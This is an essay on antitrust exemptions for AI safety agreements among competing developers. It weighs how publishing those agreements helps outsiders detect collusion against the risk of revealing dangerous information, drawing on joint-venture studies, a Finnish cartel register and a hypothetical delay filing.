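# Public disclosure of AI safety agreements exempt from antitrust law, and the risk of revealing dangerous information

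## Antitrust exemptions, public filings and dangerous information

Antitrust law, called competition law outside the United States, forbids rival companies from making agreements that suppress competition. An antitrust exemption is a statute under which a defined kind of agreement is not a violation, or exposes the companies to lower damages. AI companies have sought an exemption for safety agreements, in which competing developers agree to share information about risks, test models jointly, or delay or limit a model because it may be dangerous.

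Statutes that grant antitrust exemptions often require companies to report their agreements to a government agency, and require the agency to publish at least part of what they report. Customers and competitors can then check that a safety agreement is not really an agreement about prices. But an accurate description of a safety agreement may also reveal what went wrong with a model, how an attacker could exploit it, or what crimes it can now help people commit, and publishing it makes that information available to people who could misuse it.

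### What rivals may not agree

The main US antitrust rule is section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which prohibits "every contract, combination ..., or conspiracy, in restraint of trade." It applies only to agreements, so it does not cover a developer that decides on its own to hold back a model, even if customers lose out. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, weighing the benefits for competition against the harm. But agreements to fix prices, divide markets or limit output are ordinarily illegal per se, which means the companies get no chance to justify them.

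A coordinated delay looks much like a limit on output because it is, in form, an agreement among competitors to stop developing or releasing products. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, examines one such scheme, which the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in 2023. Under the scheme, developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops work on it and notifies the others, who stop work on similar models. The developers then investigate the capability and find a remedy, and work resumes once the model meets defined safety thresholds.

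In Felstead's analysis, the legal risk rises with the firmness of the commitment, from small if each company decides for itself under public pressure to large if they all sign a formal pact. Separate contracts with a common auditor would be easier to defend than a pact, though one firm's failed test would still shut off another firm's output. The commitments, duties to notify, verification and penalties for defecting that would make a delay hold are also the evidence a plaintiff would use to prove that an agreement exists.

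A good purpose may not protect an agreement from antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association had banned competitive bidding among its members and argued that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected the argument as "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act." Felstead concedes that a court might be more lenient with AI developers, since the harms they fear are catastrophic and would fall largely on people who are not party to any transaction, but a company's lawyers cannot count on that leniency.

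Courts would be more likely to apply the rule of reason to joint testing or the exchange of incident reports, but companies seem wary even of these. OpenAI and Anthropic limited a 2025 joint evaluation exercise to publicly released models. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) gives fear of regulatory scrutiny as one possible explanation.

Private plaintiffs, as well as the government, can enforce antitrust law. Under the Clayton Act of 1914, anyone who suffers a loss of business or property through an antitrust violation can sue for three times that loss (treble damages) plus lawyers' fees, and consumers can join in a class action. Suppose ten million subscribers to a chatbot each lost $2 of value because the developers had agreed to hold back a better model. The total loss would be $20 million and the judgment $60 million, and the plaintiffs may collect all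 of it from any one of the companies that took part. State attorneys general can sue too. They and private plaintiffs can still sue if federal officials decide not to prosecute, so a reassuring letter from the Justice Department protects a company much less than a statutory exemption would.

On September 18, 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in California, on behalf of a proposed nationwide class, over an alleged agreement to slow AI development. According to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), the plaintiffs place most of the coordination on September 12, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging an industry-wide slowdown and leaders at the other three companies publicly agreed. They also cite a July statement in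 which senior employees of several AI developers acknowledged the competitive pressure against slowing down alone. The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own or to companies asking Congress for an exemption. All of the alleged conduct described here was public, and the plaintiffs would have had much less to start from if the companies had agreed in private.

### The dispute of 2026

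Developers have sought legal clarity since at least 2023, when Anthropic asked regulators for guidance on permissible safety coordination, according to comments that the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market research group, sent to the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The two agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and opened an inquiry into new ones in February 2026. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators tried to put a narrow exemption for AI companies into the annual defense policy bill. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that developers must slow the growth of AI capabilities so that risk prevention can keep up, and asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations."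 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that the work could begin without an exemption. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, however, describes the companies' approach to Congress and regulators as a request for a broad exemption. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) quotes the FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, giving his personal opinion on September 15 that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek new regulation and an antitrust exemption together, because the regulation would shield them from new challengers. A month earlier, Ferguson had pointed to near-weekly model releases, which a coordinated delay would make rarer, as a sign of healthy competition, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026).

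### Exemption, notification and publicity

Congress can remove antitrust liability entirely, as it did in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 for companies that exchange indicators of a cyber threat for security purposes. It can also limit damages while preserving the right to sue, as it did for joint research in the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which can restrict plaintiffs to recovering their actual losses. As Felstead notes, that act excludes agreements that restrict output, so it would not cover a coordinated delay. If it did, the $60 million judgment in the example above would fall to $20 million.

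To gain an exemption, companies may have to file a written notification with a government agency. A notification typically names the parties and describes what they plan to do together. It also limits the exemption, because officials or a court can treat anything the companies later do that they did not describe as unprotected. The government may publish part of the notification as a public notice, for example in the *Federal Register*, its daily journal. The confidential filing is the part that only named officials may read.

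Publishing exempt agreements restores some of the outside scrutiny that an antitrust exemption removes. The exemption benefits the companies, but abusing it would harm people who have no say in the agreement, such as a subscriber who loses $2 or a small developer shut out of the market by a joint "safety standard." Ordinarily they could sue, and a court could then order the companies to hand over internal documents. An exemption removes much of that threat, and with it the means by which outsiders would have learned what happened.

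Companies can also use safety as an excuse for anticompetitive agreements. A contributor to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a survey of antitrust experts, warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards and justifying them by safety. Outsiders can't rely on companies to volunteer the details of their agreements. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced an agreement to share safety information in March 2025. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, found very few public details of how it works. The lack of detail makes it hard for outsiders to rule out collusion, though it isn't evidence of collusion.

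### Information hazards and the Freedom of Information Act

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "information hazard" in 2011 for the risk that spreading true information may cause harm directly or enable somebody to do harm. This differs from misinformation, which a correction can at least partly repair, because there is nothing to correct in, for example, an accurate set of instructions for making a pathogen.

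Safety agreements tend to involve dangerous information because that is what developers most need to share with each other. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's comments reproduce the Frontier Model Forum's list of information worth sharing, which includes jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to ignore its safeguards) and data poisoning (corrupting the material from which a model learns). The comments also describe Anthropic's Mythos model, which could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and others a preview for defensive work, and some antitrust experts said this coalition risked violating section 1. A full public account of such a project might settle the antitrust concern, but if it came out before the companies had fixed the flaws, it would also show attackers where to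 find them.

A filing can contain trade secrets, whose release would lose the company money, and information hazards, whose release could hurt other people. A single sentence can be both. Companies have a strong incentive to describe valuable or embarrassing information as dangerous, because danger is a more respectable reason for secrecy. An official without technical training may find it hard to tell which reason applies.

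A document left out of the *Federal Register* can still become public. Under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) of 1966, anyone can request a filing that an agency holds, and the agency must release it unless one of nine exemptions applies. These exemptions concern the secrecy of records, not antitrust liability. Exemption 1 covers information that the government has properly classified to protect national defense or foreign policy. Exemption 3 covers records that another statute requires or allows the government to withhold, and any such statute passed since late 2009 must expressly cite the FOIA provision. Exemption 4 protects trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information obtained from outside the government, which would include much of what an AI developer files. Exemption 5 protects internal deliberation, such as drafts and legal advice, so it may cover an official's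 memorandum about a safety agreement but not ordinarily the companies' own filing. None of these four exemptions covers information simply because it could endanger the public. Under them, an agency can withhold a dangerous passage only if it is properly classified, covered by a statute that Congress writes for the purpose, or also confidential business information. A requester who is refused can sue, and the agency must then justify the secrecy to a judge who considers the matter afresh.

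### Four choices

Whoever drafts an exemption must decide what the companies file, which could be the whole agreement (including the test results that trigger a delay and the conditions that end it), a summary, or only their names and a general purpose. A filing with little detail reveals little to an attacker, but it also does little to help officials tell a real safety threshold from a pretext for holding back a product.

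An agreement could be disclosed only to a few lawyers at the Justice Department, to other agencies and congressional committees as well, or to the public. Each additional reader might notice collusion, but might also leak what they read. Readers' expertise matters as much as their number. An antitrust lawyer will recognize a cartel but may not recognize a usable description of a cyberattack, and a security specialist may spot the attack but miss the cartel.

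The date of release is a separate choice, because some information becomes less dangerous over time. A software flaw becomes much less useful to attackers once users have installed the fix, while a method for making a pathogen may stay dangerous for decades. But private antitrust plaintiffs ordinarily have four years to sue for damages, so a filing that the government releases in the fifth year may reach them too late.

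The last choice is who can challenge secrecy. The companies that mark a passage as dangerous will not contest their own marking, and the official who accepts it risks less personally by withholding too much than by releasing something that later does harm. FOIA lets any member of the public ask a judge to review the decision. If Congress blocks such challenges with a withholding statute under Exemption 3, someone else needs the right to see the withheld passage and a reason to object.

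## What outsiders can do with a published agreement

Once the government publishes an exempt agreement, people outside government can look for signs of collusion that officials missed or ignored. Competitors left out of the agreement, customers, journalists and academic researchers are the most likely to look. They need to know who takes part, what the agreement covers, how long it lasts and what it is for.

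### Competitors, customers and journalists

A competitor that an agreement shuts out often notices the harm first, because it loses a partner, a supplier or a market. In August 2025, X Corp. and X.AI sued Apple and OpenAI over the exclusive integration of ChatGPT into Apple's products. According to JURIST's *X targets Apple and OpenAI in antitrust lawsuit* (2025), they put Apple's share of the US smartphone market at 65 percent and OpenAI's share of the chatbot market at 80 percent. They could name the parties and describe the arrangement because Apple had announced it. A small developer would need to know who had joined a safety agreement and what it covered to tell whether the members were denying it something important, such as shared tests that customers have come to expect. However, competitors may attack an agreement only because it strengthens their rivals.

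Customers also need dates, because they have to show that they paid more, or got less, while the agreement was in force. Michelle Sovinsky's *Do Research Joint Ventures Serve a Collusive Function?* (2022) describes a suit that California gas station owners brought against Equilon, a joint venture of Shell and Texaco. The owners accused it of fixing gasoline prices from 1998 to 2001, and alleged that executives had destroyed documents from their meetings. But anyone could compare the venture's starting date with market prices. When it began, inflation-adjusted crude oil prices were at their lowest since 1930, yet wholesale gasoline prices were 20 to 40 cents a gallon higher. That was suspicious but did not prove a violation. In a similar case, *Texaco Inc. v. Dagher* (2006), the Supreme Court held that a lawful joint venture's pricing of its own products is not illegal per se.

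Customers can sue over a secret agreement too, but they are likely to find out about it late. Scarcella (2025), in *AI users sue Microsoft in antitrust class action over OpenAI deal*, reports that consumers sued in October 2025 over a deal the companies had made early in OpenAI's development. The consumers say that Microsoft used the secret agreement to restrict the computing power available for ChatGPT and that this drove up subscription prices. Courts can extend the four-year limit on damages suits when defendants have concealed a violation, but the plaintiffs must then also prove the concealment.

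The stated purpose is the most useful part of a published agreement for journalists, who can compare it with the developers' releases and prices. Suppose a notice said that five developers would delay, for up to six months, any model that failed a test for helping to make biological weapons. If all five also held back cheap coding models that nobody had called dangerous, the stated purpose would not explain the delay, and reporters could ask why. They cannot make this comparison for the Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement because the Forum has published so little about how it works.

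### How plaintiffs used public statements in the slowdown case

To win under section 1 of the Sherman Act, private plaintiffs must prove that competitors made an agreement, that it unreasonably restrained trade and that it cost the plaintiffs money. The agreement is often the hardest part to prove. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that plaintiffs must allege facts that make an agreement plausible, and that alleging that competitors behaved alike is not enough. Plaintiffs usually have to do this before they can demand the companies' internal documents, so they depend heavily on what is already public.

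The September 2026 class action over an alleged AI slowdown shows that outsiders can build a lawsuit on public statements. The plaintiffs sued six days after Amodei's essay was published. They treat the essay, and the replies that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind posted the day it appeared, as the core of the agreement. Their theory of harm, as Huamani reports, is that a paid subscription is worth less if rivals agree that progress "should be slower than competition would otherwise produce."

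The plaintiffs are prudent not to challenge the companies' requests to Congress, since courts generally protect competitors who jointly petition the government. But in his essay, Amodei both asked the government for a waiver and urged other developers to cooperate. Altman's reply that the work could begin without an exemption may help the plaintiffs, because it suggests that the companies meant to do more than lobby.

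The case still has large gaps. Four executives can support the same policy without agreeing to do anything about it, and their statements don't establish which models they would hold back, for how long, or how each company would check on the others. A notification would fill most of these gaps, because it would amount to a dated admission by named companies that they had an agreement, with a description of what it covered. Companies' lawyers therefore have reason to worry that plaintiffs would use a public notice as a guide for lawsuits.

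How much this should worry them depends on the exemption. If the statute says that notified conduct is not a violation, the notice gives plaintiffs an agreement they cannot successfully attack, and they have to look for conduct outside its terms. If it only limits damages, as the cooperative research act does, the notice could leave the companies worse off. In the earlier example of the chatbot subscribers, a judgment would cost $60 million without a notification and $20 million with one. If the companies had a 10 percent chance of losing without a notification, their expected loss would be $6 million. Filing would save them money unless publicity raised that chance above 30 percent. (This leaves out legal fees, which the act lets a winning defendant recover if the claim was frivolous or made in bad faith.)

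Many companies have accepted the risk. Between 1985 and 1999 they registered 785 research ventures under the act, knowing that the government would publish their names. But nobody knows how many other ventures chose not to register. Most of the registered ventures were also agreements to do research together, which are much easier to defend than an agreement to delay a product.

### What researchers learned from American filings

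A research joint venture is an agreement in which companies share what they learn from research and development. For each venture that registers under the act, the government publishes the members' names and a general description of their work. Economists have combined these notices with companies' financial accounts to test whether the ventures help rivals to collude. In the two main studies, researchers had no access to minutes, emails or secret price agreements, so they inferred collusion from which companies joined and what happened to them.

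*Do research joint ventures serve a collusive function?*, a working paper by Goeree and Helland, was an early version of Sovinsky's study (Goeree is Sovinsky's former name). It relies on a change to the Justice Department's leniency program, under which the first cartel member to confess avoids prosecution. In 1993 the department made leniency automatic for a company that confessed before any investigation had begun, and extended protection to its executives. The following year it offered leniency to individuals who came forward on their own. Applications rose from about one a year to more than one a month. Colluding became riskier because any partner might confess first, but the benefits of joint research did not change. If companies then became less likely to join research ventures, some of them had probably been joining to collude.

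Sovinsky took the members' names from the *Federal Register* for 1986 to 2001 and used them to measure each venture's power in its market. The measure is the sum of the members' squared market shares, divided by the same sum for all firms in the industry. In a market where four firms hold 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent, the industry sum is 0.30. A venture between the two largest firms would have a sum of 0.25 and a measure of 0.83, while one between the two smallest would have a sum of 0.05 and a measure of 0.17. Readers could not tell these ventures apart from a notice that gave only the number of members.

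After the leniency changes, the probability of joining a venture fell by an average of 41 percent among computer and semiconductor manufacturers, 34 percent among telecommunications firms and 33 percent among petroleum refiners. In most of these markets, the probability fell more for ventures with more market power, which is harder to explain by a general loss of interest in joint research.

These percentages are large partly because joining was already rare. A computer or electronics manufacturer had about a 1 percent chance of joining a given venture in a year, and the policy change cut that by roughly 0.3 percentage points. When Sovinsky pooled companies from all industries, the drop was only 1.5 to 4 percent. A 2019 draft of *Do Research Joint Ventures Serve a Collusive Function?* had put the average drop at 30 percent, so the estimates also depend on the model and sample.

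Timing is another weakness. The internet stock boom began around 1995, telecommunications companies were reorganizing after the breakup of AT&T, and Sovinsky concedes that such events may explain part of her results. She repeated the test using false dates for the leniency policy change, in years near the true one, and found almost no negative effect. But telecommunications firms seemed to respond to the 1993 change, while computer firms and refiners responded only after the change for individuals, and letting the date vary by industry makes it easier to find a match by chance. Even if the policy caused the drop, the result doesn't identify any particular venture as a cartel or show that customers paid more.

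Duso, Röller and Seldeslachts (2010), in *Collusion through Joint R&D*, used market shares instead. They reasoned that joint research lowers costs, which lets members sell more and take business from other firms. Collusion leads members to sell less to raise prices, and firms outside the venture pick up some of the lost sales.

The effect appears in a simple market where six identical firms each choose how much to produce, the price is 100 minus total output, and each unit costs 16 to make. Each firm produces 12 units, and the price is 28. If five of them form a venture and collude, their combined output falls from 60 units to 28, and the sixth firm raises its output from 12 to 28. The price rises to 44, and the members' share of the market falls from 83 to 50 percent. If the venture's research instead cuts the members' unit cost to 9 and they keep competing, they produce 70 units, the price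 falls to 23, and their share rises to 91 percent.

Duso and his coauthors applied this test to the 785 registered ventures, using a statistical model that allowed for each company's earlier market share and research spending. Members of ventures between non-competing companies gained 3.4 percentage points of market share over three years, although this estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of about 2 points. Members of ventures that included direct competitors showed no significant change on average, but those linked to a large share of their competitors lost 2.8 points. They estimate that the danger of collusion begins when a company's links cover about 18 percent of its competitors.

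A company's links to its competitors were often spread over several ventures. In 1999 Chevron met 9 of its 31 competitors through its research ventures, but no more than 5 in any one venture. In 1997 Texas Instruments met 22 of its 127 competitors, but no more than 11 in any one venture. Someone who read each notice separately would have missed about half of these connections. The researchers found them by combining the notices, which was possible because every notice named the venture's members.

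The market-share test cannot rule out every explanation for lost sales other than a cartel. The researchers considered one alternative, that large groups are badly run, and rejected it because large networks of companies that did not compete with each other gained market share. They could match only 1,013 of the 5,755 for-profit participants to financial data, so their results mainly describe large, publicly traded companies.

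A more basic problem for AI safety agreements is that an honest coordinated delay would fail the test. If five developers held back a dangerous model and a sixth did not, the sixth would gain customers, just as it would if the five were colluding. To tell the two apart, researchers would need to know what triggered the delay and what would end it. Statistics would also be of little help, because the economists had hundreds of ventures in dozens of industries, whereas an AI exemption might produce a handful of agreements among the same few companies. Outsiders would have to examine each agreement individually.

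Secrecy would have prevented most of this research. If the Justice Department had published only the number of filings each year, Sovinsky could have plotted the decline in new ventures but could not have compared powerful ventures with weak ones. Duso and his coauthors could not have separated members from non-members. Even the public notices had a serious gap. Companies must report changes in membership but not the end of a venture, so Sovinsky had to assume that each venture ended in the last year that anyone joined it.

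### Finland's register of legal cartels

Outsiders can learn things from a full agreement that they could not learn from a list of its members. Finland began registering cartels under a 1958 law meant to collect information about them, not to deter them. Apart from bid rigging, cartels remained legal until 1993. Hyytinen, Steen and Toivanen (2018), in *An Anatomy of Cartel Contracts*, went through the register's archive by hand and recorded the main terms of 898 cartels. For 108 nationwide manufacturing cartels, they also recorded 14 other kinds of clause, including those on monitoring, meetings, new competitors and shared technology.

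Most manufacturing cartels divided the market by territory or product and did not fix prices. Cartels outside manufacturing fixed prices more often. The cartels that set production or sales quotas tended to have the most elaborate contracts, with clauses on monitoring, enforcement, fines and settling disputes. Hyytinen and colleagues have said elsewhere that a lack of data on such agreements had held back research on how cartels work. Members of an illegal cartel have good reason not to write down its rules, so the Finnish contracts are a rare record of what companies agree to when they don't need to hide it from the authorities.

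A serious safety agreement would contain many of the same clauses as a quota cartel's, including monitoring and fines, so an outsider can't treat those clauses as evidence of bad faith. A rule that lets the delay continue after the danger has passed, or one that makes it hard for a new competitor to join, would be better evidence.

The contracts show what companies intended, which may differ from what they did. The sample may also be missing cartels that the authority never suspected, because at first companies had to register only if it contacted them. Legal cartels may have differed from illegal ones, although Finland's legal cartels, like illegal ones, generally had to enforce their own agreements. Officials interviewed by the researchers could recall only one agreement that ended up in court.

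The Finnish study is weaker evidence for immediate publication than the American ones. The researchers did their work years after the register had closed, and they thank the Finnish Competition Authority for granting them access to the data. The study needed a complete archive and permission to read it, but it didn't need each contract to be published when the companies signed it.

### Could an expert agency do this alone?

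Arguably, an agency with the full filing does not need outsiders. It can read the confidential terms, compel companies to produce documents and hire people who understand the technology. In the memory chip cartel of the early 2000s, Micron sought leniency from the Justice Department and avoided criminal fines. Samsung, Hynix, Infineon and Elpida pleaded guilty and paid more than $732 million. Several of the companies had belonged to research ventures together, but a confession exposed the cartel, not public notices in the *Federal Register*. The department can also do its own research. Sovinsky cites a 2002 working paper from its Antitrust Division that examined details of the filers' contracts, which go well beyond what a public notice must contain.

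An agency can have all this information and not use it. According to a congressional report that Sovinsky cites, by 1993 federal agencies had never challenged a joint production venture unless it also involved joint marketing. Perhaps none of the other ventures deserved a challenge, but the agencies' rules of thumb could also miss signs of collusion. Under guidelines they followed until December 2024, the agencies would ordinarily leave a research collaboration alone if at least three independent and comparable research efforts remained. Chevron's ventures could easily have passed that test, since 22 of its 31 competitors were outside them. Yet Chevron was linked to 29 percent of its competitors, well above the 18 percent at which Duso and his coauthors found signs of collusion. The department had all of those filings, but outside economists published the pattern.

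An agency's attention also changes with its leadership. The current FTC chair is suspicious of AI companies that ask for an exemption, but a successor might welcome them, and neither would necessarily hear from the people an agreement harms. A developer refused access to a shared test knows about the refusal, but an official reading the agreement may not. If the notice is secret, the developer may not know there is an agreement to complain about. Congress may also be hard to persuade. Huamani quotes Senator Josh Hawley as saying that "there is no world" in which he would grant the companies an exemption, because they could use it to collude. A promise of private oversight does little to answer that objection.

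Outsiders depend on the agency in turn. They can see that five companies delayed their models, but they usually can't judge whether the test results justified the delay, and publishing those results might be dangerous. They can still do much of their work without them. Neither Sovinsky's study nor the one by Duso and his coauthors required a technical description of what the companies had discovered. Sovinsky's used the members' names, the filing dates, the field of research and whether the members intended to patent their results. The other study needed even less from the filings, mainly who belonged to each venture and when.

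## What a filing can give away

A reporter checking a safety agreement for collusion and a spy looking for a model to steal would want many of the same details. Suppose three developers, Alder, Birch and Cedar, agree to delay release for 60 days after tests show that a new model has a dangerous biology-related capability. A fourth developer, Dogwood, has a model nearly as capable and does not join. The three companies file this notification to gain an antitrust exemption, and the government publishes it in full.

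| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Parties | Alder, Birch and Cedar |
| Date | Signed on March 1, effective the same day |
| Risk | A model could substantially help someone make a biological weapon |
| Evidence | Alder's newest unreleased model exceeded the agreed danger threshold on two of five biology tests, and an outside evaluator got the same result |
| Scope of the restriction | None of the three will release a model that exceeds the threshold, but they may keep using and improving such models internally |
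| Duration | 60 days, ending on April 30 |
| Security measures | Alder keeps the model on an isolated computing cluster at one site, and 40 employees have access |
| Conditions for ending | The delay ends early if new safeguards block 99 percent of dangerous requests in the evaluator's test |

### What different readers could infer

Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, classified hazards by how the information spreads and by the harm it does. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, which may be enough for a skilled person to work out the details. An attention hazard arises when publicity points people toward something dangerous that was already public. A signaling hazard arises when an action reveals a hidden fact about whoever took it. As for the harm, an enemy hazard strengthens someone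 who wants to hurt you, while a competitiveness hazard strengthens a competitor, who may intend no harm. One sentence in a filing can pose several of these hazards. Bostrom did not try to rank the hazards or weigh them against the benefits of openness, so his categories can help an official find hazards but don't determine what to publish.

Naming the parties is risky mainly because of what signing implies. A company would have little reason to sign unless it had, or soon expected to have, a model near the threshold, so a hostile state learns which companies are worth spying on. Chinese developers have kept up with American ones through distillation, the training of a model on the outputs of a stronger one. As Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* points out, access to any one of several comparable models could be enough, so the state might turn to Dogwood,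 which it can see did not sign. Criminals learn whose employees to bribe or threaten. Dogwood learns that three competitors will be held back for a while, and an investor might sell shares in those three and buy Dogwood's.

The date reveals little until a reader combines it with other facts. If Alder usually tests a model two weeks after training ends, Dogwood can work out roughly when Alder finished training and compare that with its own progress. A hostile state could search for messages from that period among those it had already stolen, and an investor could look for suspicious share sales just before March 1. A criminal would gain almost nothing. For Alder, disclosing the date mostly risks harming its competitiveness.

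The stated risk is so general that it poses only a mild attention hazard. A criminal who had never thought of asking a chatbot about pathogens might now try, and a hostile state might put more money into biology. Dogwood has a reason to run its own biology tests, which would be good, and investors may expect new regulation. If the companies named the laboratory step the model helped with, the entry would become an idea hazard, because readers could seek help with that step from models already on the market.

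A hostile state learns from the evidence that current training methods are enough to reach the threshold (an idea hazard) and that the model stayed below it on three of the five tests. If the companies included the test questions and the model's answers, those would be a data hazard that a criminal could use directly. Dogwood could compare the results with its own and estimate how far behind it is. Investors might take the results as good news, since a model that knows enough biology to be dangerous could also be valuable to drug companies.

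Disclosing scope and duration is mostly a competitiveness hazard. Dogwood learns that it can court the other companies' customers until late April with little risk that any of them will release a stronger model. An investor can estimate the cost of the delay. If Alder expected the model to bring in $5 million a day, 60 days would cost it $300 million. A criminal can infer that models just below the threshold will stay on sale, and can work out when to start testing the new one. These entries are also an enemy hazard, because they show a hostile state that Alder will keep running and improving the model for two months while theft is the only way to get it.

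The security measures are the details in a filing that would most clearly help an enemy. A hostile state would learn that it needs to get into one building or recruit one of 40 people, and a criminal gang could use the same facts to plan a theft and demand a ransom. Dogwood might copy the measures. The few investors who know how could judge whether a theft is likely.

Spies and criminals learn from the condition for ending the delay that one dangerous request in 100 may still get through. Dogwood might adopt 99 percent as its own standard whether or not that is high enough, an example of what Bostrom calls a template hazard. Investors would watch the evaluator for signs of an early release.

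### The delay as a signal

Even if the government published only the parties and the fact of a delay, readers would learn something important, because competitors rarely give up revenue together without a reason. For example, a hostile state might think there is a 20 percent chance that an American developer has reached the capability. It might expect a notice 60 percent of the time if a developer has reached it, and 5 percent of the time if none has, because of excessive caution or a faulty test. Out of 100 such situations, 12 would produce a notice because of a real capability and 4 would produce one without it. A notice should therefore raise the state's estimate from 20 to 75 percent. The absence of a notice should lower it to about 10 percent, so a government that reliably publishes every delay also reveals information when it doesn't publish a notice.

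This calculation assumes that the delay could only concern biology. The bill introduced in Congress in July 2026 would require developers to notify the Justice Department before a coordinated delay. It covers six categories of risk, including chemical, nuclear and cyber weapons, serious risks to critical infrastructure, and a substantial loss of people's ability to oversee or disable AI. Readers of a bare notice under such a law would have to guess which risk was the reason, and a longer list of permitted reasons would make that harder.

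Knowing that a capability exists can help someone reproduce it. In Bostrom's example, demonstrating that a nuclear bomb is possible makes others more likely to succeed in building one. A developer that trails Alder could similarly justify spending more on the same kind of model. But it would be less surprised than a physicist in 1945, because AI developers already expect the leading models to keep improving.

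Secrecy is also risky because, as Bostrom notes, an adversary who discovers that someone is trying to hide an idea may conclude that it is valuable. When companies release new models almost every week, a two-month gap at three of them would attract attention even without a notice. But official confirmation can still matter to people who already suspect the truth, which Bostrom calls a recognition hazard. A foreign government that could ignore a rumor may feel it has to respond once the US government acknowledges the capability.

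### Does publication help attackers or defenders more?

The law professor Peter Swire proposed a way to answer this question in 2004. He wanted to explain why computer scientists say there is "no security through obscurity" while military officers warn that "loose lips sink ships." According to the summary in Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, Swire asked how much a disclosure helps attackers, by pointing out a weakness they would have missed, and how much it helps defenders, by showing them how to fix the weakness or alerting more of them to it. The answers give four cases.

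| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain | Open source |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military | Information sharing |

How well secrecy works depends partly on how often an attacker can try. Swire (2001), in *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, gives the example of a military base, where nobody expects the military to reveal the location of the defenses. Secrecy works well there because attackers may get only one chance. It works less well for a firewall, which hackers can easily test again and again, learning something each time. As CITP's *Security by Obscurity* explains the argument, secrecy makes more sense when probing is "impossible, expensive, or pointless."

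Alder's security measures belong in the military case. Knowing where the model is and how many people have access to it could save a spy months of work. Without the filing, the spy might have to try burglary or recruiting an employee, and a failed attempt might alert Alder. Alder's staff already know the arrangements, and outsiders could do little to improve them. The entry would also hardly help anyone looking for collusion, so the government loses little by withholding it.

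The condition for ending the delay is closer to the open source case. Once Alder releases the model, anyone with an account can test its safeguards. If each dangerous request has an independent 1 percent chance of getting through, someone who makes 300 attempts has a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). An attacker can discover this by trying. But outside researchers who saw the 99 percent figure in the notice could warn Alder before the release that it was too low, and journalists could check whether the delay ended when it should have. Secrecy would be more useful if Alder quickly closed the accounts of people who kept trying, because probing would then be harder.

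Detailed test results help both defenders and attackers a great deal, which makes them a case for information sharing. Dogwood needs them to find out whether its own model has the same problem, and companies that make synthetic DNA could use them to decide which orders to check more closely. An attacker could use them to decide what to ask the model. Swire concluded that disclosure helps defenders more when there are many of them and they can't be reached without also reaching attackers. Here, a few developers and DNA suppliers could receive the results privately, but the public still couldn't judge whether the danger justified the delay.

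These classifications are rough. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) describes the model as "semi-mathematical" because it ranks factors as high or low without attaching numbers. Two careful officials could classify the same entry differently. Because the model concerns security, anyone applying it to a safety agreement has to weigh the value of detecting collusion separately.

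### How long the secret matters

Knowing that Alder has reached a capability helps other developers much less once they have reached it too. In April 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model (one that anyone can download and modify). It performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, released eight months earlier. DeepSeek's own results implied a gap of about two months. CAISI's estimate is more credible because CAISI chose its tests without regard to the results and included some that were not public.

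Eight months is a large gap. On CAISI's scale, every additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a given task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 460 points more than DeepSeek's model, so its odds are about 12 times better. On a task that GPT-5.5 solves half the time, DeepSeek's model would succeed about 7 percent of the time.

Other estimates are shorter or cover a wider range. The research group Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. In a separate comparison, it found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps of 4 to 14 months. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, gives a gap of four to seven months for cyber capabilities, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The head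 of the Frontier Model Forum has testified that the American lead, once 12 to 18 months, was down to 4 to 6. The lead may be growing again. In late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) put the possible gap at up to nine months.

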